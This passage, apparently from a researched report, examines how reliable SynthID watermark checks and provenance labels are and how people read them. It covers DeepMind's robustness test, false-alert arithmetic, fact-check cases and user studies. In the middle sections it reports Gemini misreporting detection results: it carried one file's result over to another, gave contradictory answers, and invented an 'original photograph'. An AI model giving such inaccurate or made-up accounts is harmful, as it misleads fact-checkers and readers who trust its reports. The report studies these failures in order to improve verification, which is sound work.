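Suppose the flood was real, and the person had uploaded a photograph of it and asked ChatGPT only to brighten the sky. The edited file could have the same two types of signal as the picture of the invented flood. OpenAI says that a signal alone does not show whether its tools generated or edited a picture, or how much they changed. Content Credentials may include more detail, but the stripped copy and the screenshot no longer have it, so the Detector would give the same result for them whether the flood was real or invented.

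## How reliable are the AI checks, and do people read them correctly?

In Google DeepMind's own test, SynthID missed very few watermarks, even in heavily altered pictures. Most of the mistakes journalists have reported since then involved Gemini's answers. User studies also suggest that people can misread a correct result.

DeepMind tested SynthID-O, the version of SynthID it offers to partner companies. Journalists and fact-checkers tested the Gemini-based check in January, July and October 2026, and the SynthID Detector in October. None of these tests covered the "About this image" panel. The panel also looks for SynthID, so a weakness in the watermark could affect it, but mistakes in Gemini's text probably would not.

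### How well did SynthID do in DeepMind's test?

Gowal and colleagues used 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection for testing image software. They applied 30 everyday changes to the photographs, each at random strengths and at its most severe setting.

The researchers set SynthID-O's threshold so that it reported a watermark in an average of 0.1% of unmarked pictures (the false positive rate) under the most severe changes. They then measured the share of watermarked pictures in which it found the watermark (the true positive rate).

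| Type of change | Watermarks found, random strength | Watermarks found, most severe setting |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 changes | 99.98% | 99.72% |
| Combinations of changes only | 99.96% | 98.06% |

SynthID-O found the watermark in every unchanged picture. The second-best system in the comparison, WAM, found 83.37% of watermarks under the most severe changes.

The 0.1% was the researchers' choice. A higher threshold would produce fewer false positives but miss more watermarks. To set the threshold for real use, Gowal and colleagues recommend comparing each picture's score with the scores of pictures known to have no watermark. If *k* of *n* such pictures score at least as high as the new one, they calculate:

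p = (1 + k) / (n + 1)

If nine of 9,999 unmarked pictures score at least as high, p is 10/10,000, or 0.1%. Software that reports a watermark only when p is 0.1% or less should have a false positive rate of at most 0.1%, provided the comparison pictures resemble the ones people upload. Comparing the score with those of watermarked pictures shows whether it is unusually low for a watermarked picture. The software can decline to answer if the two comparisons are inconclusive.

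The test covered everyday changes, so it did not measure how well SynthID withstands a determined attacker. An attacker might have another AI model redraw a picture, which can remove the watermark, or forge a watermark on a real photograph so that people dismiss it as AI. The results also provide little evidence about flat logos and sparse drawings, because the researchers chose photographs, which they considered the most likely source of misinformation.

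Reading the message hidden in the watermark was harder than detecting the watermark. Under the most severe combinations of image changes, SynthID-O read 89.46% of the message's bits correctly. Errors in reading the message could matter if Google relies on it to tell one company's watermark from another's.

### What would these rates mean for 10,000 pictures?

Even a very low false positive rate can produce many wrong alerts if few pictures have a watermark. Suppose someone checks 10,000 pictures with software that finds 99.72% of watermarks and has a false positive rate of 0.1%.

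| | 1,000 pictures have a watermark | 10 pictures have a watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | About 997 | About 10 |
| Wrong alerts | 9 | About 10 |
| Share of alerts that are wrong | About 0.9% | About 50% |

The software is equally accurate in both cases, but the second has so many unmarked pictures that the 0.1% it wrongly flags are about as numerous as all the watermarked ones. People who check a picture because it looks suspicious are probably closer to the first case. An archivist who runs the software on thousands of old press photographs is closer to the second and should expect a large share of the alerts to be wrong.

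A clean result, meaning one that reports no watermark, can also mislead, because some AI tools do not use SynthID. In the first case, suppose 500 of the 9,000 unmarked pictures came from such tools. Almost all 500 would get a clean result, as would the three or so watermarked pictures that the software missed. About 5.6% of the 8,994 clean results would be AI images. A better decoder would hardly change this figure, because nearly all of those images have no watermark to find.

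These are not published error rates for the SynthID Detector website, which may use another version of SynthID and a different threshold.

### Fakes that SynthID helped to expose

In July 2026, a picture of the US senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed spread on Reddit and X. It was plausible because McConnell had gone into hospital on 14 June and had made few public appearances since. According to eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026), the fact-checking website Snopes found Google's SynthID watermark in the picture on 8 July and determined that AI had generated it.

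The watermark has also helped identify pictures made with another company's tools. Full Fact's *AI image of Shabana Mahmood wearing keffiyeh headscarf circulating online* (2026) reported in September that a supposed photograph of the British home secretary had a SynthID watermark showing that it was made with OpenAI's tools.

Both fakes came from companies that use SynthID, and the fact-checkers had access to a tool that could find the watermark. In a small test by eWeek's reporter, the choice of tool mattered. Gemini identified a cropped picture from Google's own AI but not one from ChatGPT, as Google's instructions would lead a user to expect. OpenAI's checking page detected an original ChatGPT picture but missed a screenshot of it. That one failure is consistent with DeepMind's results, because high laboratory scores do not guarantee success with any particular copy of a picture.

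### When Gemini gets the answer wrong

To answer a question about a watermark, Gemini has to run the SynthID check on the right file and then report the result accurately. It can fail at either step even if the watermark software works perfectly.

Schenk's *Warning* gives a clear example from Lead Stories, the fact-checking website he co-founded. He used an AI picture of a robot, a real photograph of a fact-checker and a short video of each. He ran four chats with Gemini, starting two with a real file and two with an AI one. In each chat, he asked whether the file had a SynthID watermark, then uploaded its real or AI counterpart and asked again.

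Gemini repeated its first result for the second file every time. It therefore reported a watermark in the real photograph when the robot came first, and none in the robot when the order was reversed. Colleagues reproduced the problem with other files. Gemini's screen showed each time that it was contacting a detection tool, so Schenk suspected that it mixed up the results afterwards. Google told Lead Stories on 16 July 2026 that it had released a fix worldwide, and Lead Stories' own tests appeared to confirm this.

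An earlier case is harder to explain. In January 2026 the White House posted a picture of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest. Less than an hour before, the homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, had posted a version of the same scene in which Levy Armstrong looked composed. The Intercept's *Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide* recounts three attempts to learn from Gemini whether Google's AI had altered the White House picture:

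- In its first answer, Gemini reported that SynthID had found signs of Google's AI in the picture and in a cropped copy.
- Later that day, it called the picture "an authentic photograph" without mentioning SynthID, and described Levy Armstrong as looking stoic.
- Less than an hour after that, it reported that SynthID showed the picture was not made with Google AI.

The second answer was wrong whether or not the picture had a watermark. It described the expression in Noem's version, and the White House did not dispute that its own picture was doctored. The first and third answers contradict each other, but nobody established which was right. SynthID may have falsely detected a watermark or missed a real one, or Gemini may have misreported SynthID's result. Google could not reproduce the first answer and asked for the exact wording of the question, which The Intercept had not kept. It is also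 unclear whether the fault that Lead Stories later found affected the answers.

Gemini can also add false details to a correct result. Novak (2026), in *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, tested it with a picture that the news site Gizmodo had made using Gemini. The picture showed Donald Trump, the Texas politician Ken Paxton and the McDonald's mascot Grimace on a golf course. Gemini correctly identified it as generated or edited with AI, but added that the "original photograph", without Grimace, dated from March 2024. Anyone who believed this would have concluded that only the mascot was fake. As far as Gizmodo could tell, no such photograph exists. When asked to find it, Gemini linked to a post with a picture of the two men shaking hands.

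Other chatbots make similar mistakes about pictures. Full Fact recorded 39 major errors in the first five months of a trial that asked AI chatbots about false claims circulating online. Most of the models it asked about an AI-generated picture of a Ryanair cabin window wrongly identified it as real. The trial did not test SynthID, but it is a good reason to separate Gemini's watermark result from the rest of its answer.

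### When the Detector flags an apparently real photograph

The SynthID Detector avoids the mix-ups that Lead Stories found in Gemini's chats, but it has had its own problems. On 21 October 2026, two weeks after the Detector opened to everyone, Full Fact (2026) reported that it had flagged five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI. The people who posted the images denied this. Google updated the Detector after the investigation.

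These may have been false positives, in which the Detector reported watermarks that did not exist. But the denials alone cannot prove this, because people may not know everything that was done to a picture before they posted it. A colleague may have tidied up the photograph with a tool that adds a watermark, such as Reimagine in Google Photos. The Detector would then be right about the watermark, but people would be wrong to conclude that the event in the photograph never happened.

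Google's decision to update the Detector suggests that it saw a problem, which could have been in the detection or in how the website presents its results. Five disputed pictures are also too few to estimate how often the Detector is wrong.

The phrase "made or edited" is accurate but broad. The same is true of Gemini's first answer to The Intercept, that AI had probably generated or modified "all or part" of the pictures. A hurried reader may remember only that the picture was "AI".

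The Detector's clean results are also carefully worded. When Gizmodo uploaded a picture made with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, the website found no SynthID watermark. It reported that the picture was "unlikely" to have come from a partner's AI, but warned that another company's tool might have made it. Novak expects many people to conclude from the missing watermark that the picture is real.

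### Do people understand provenance labels?

People have good reason to want a label, because they are bad at spotting AI images by eye. In a 2022 experiment cited by Wu and colleagues, participants did little better than chance at telling AI-generated faces from real ones, and rated the AI faces as more trustworthy.

The most detailed experiment on C2PA displays dates from 2023. In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, Feng, Ritchie and colleagues showed 595 people in the United States and Britain a mock Twitter feed with seven images and two videos. Participants rated on a five-point scale how much they trusted each one and how much they agreed with a claim about it. They then saw the same posts with an icon that opened a C2PA record, and rated them again.

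About half the participants saw some records marked as incomplete, meaning an edit was missing from the history, or as invalid, meaning somebody had tampered with the record. The researchers did not explain these terms beforehand, because social media companies often introduce labels without explanation. The table shows how these participants' average trust changed. A post counts as honest if the claim about it was true.

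| State of the record | Change in trust, honest posts | Change in trust, deceptive posts |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | +0.19 | −0.15 |
| Incomplete | −0.53 | −0.66 |
| Invalid | −1.14 | −0.68 |

A normal record helped people slightly, both to trust honest posts and to doubt deceptive ones. An invalid record reduced trust in honest posts by more than a point, and reduced trust in deceptive posts by less. Feng and colleagues conclude that people confuse the credibility of the record with that of the picture. This matters in practice because an honest file's record can fail validation as it ages, as the Arizona image's did.

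The records helped most when they showed that a picture combined several others. Belief in the false claims about those posts fell by 0.82 to 0.92 points. The records helped less with unaltered pictures and videos. For unaltered "lifestyle" posts, which people share mainly for entertainment, belief in the claims rose by 0.21 points, but participants' judgements got no closer to the truth on average, so belief in some false claims must have risen too. A record showing that a photograph is unaltered may therefore make a false caption more convincing, which is a particular danger with out-of-context images.

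The sizes of these effects are uncertain because each participant saw only nine posts. For example, the figure for honest posts with incomplete records comes from a single news article. The deceptive posts were edited or misleadingly captioned pictures and videos from before AI images became common. The researchers also tried four names for the record, including "Content Credentials" and "Content History", and found no significant difference in how people responded.

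*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a review of research on AI-generated images and video, warns that a provenance label can encourage viewers to treat a credible record of origin as proof that the content is true.

### Labels that people miss, and pictures without labels

People may not notice an AI label at all. For *Signals of Provenance* (2025), Ide, Park and colleagues interviewed 15 sighted people and 13 who were blind or had low vision, and watched them by screen share as they looked at selected pictures, videos and audio on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. Both groups often overlooked the platforms' own AI labels and relied more on titles and comments. Parts of the interface were also poorly accessible to the blind and low-vision participants.

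Ide and colleagues did not study "About this image", and 28 interviews cannot show how common a habit is. But using the panel takes more effort than noticing many of the labels their participants missed, because users have to suspect a picture and then open a menu or tab. The panel will therefore mostly help people who already have doubts.

Platforms also display the same information differently. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) followed one AI image with Content Credentials across five platforms in February 2026. LinkedIn automatically displayed a Content Credentials icon. On Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, the AI label appeared after the poster chose to add it. Someone used to LinkedIn's icon might wrongly assume that an unlabelled picture on another platform has no credentials.

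Labels can change how people see pictures without them. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes earlier research on the "implied truth effect", in which warnings on some items make the others seem more credible. The effect persisted even when researchers explained the labelling policy to participants. If AI labels work the same way, the Detector's warning about other companies' tools may not stop people from trusting a picture with no watermark.

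Experiments with text suggest that a plain AI label makes people more sceptical but does little to help them tell true from false. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), half of a representative sample of British adults saw an article labelled as AI-generated. The label made the article seem less accurate but had limited effects beyond that.

*Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) compared a plain AI label with a sidebar showing how many of a text's claims had been verified, using three ratings from each of 81 participants. With the plain label, average trust was 6.70 for true text and 5.04 for fabricated text. With the sidebar, the averages were 8.08 and 3.93, a gap more than twice as wide. The result may not carry over to images, because a picture does not come with a list of claims to verify. But it is some reason to think that evidence about the content helps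 people more than a label that only names AI as the source.

*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) proposes testing whether provenance tools lead people to the right conclusion by following a file from its creation to a dispute about it. Researchers would edit and share the file in ordinary ways, record what happened to it, and give reviewers only the evidence they would normally have. A similar test of "About this image" could compare what users conclude from the panel with the picture's true history, including cases where the watermark is missing or the caption is false.
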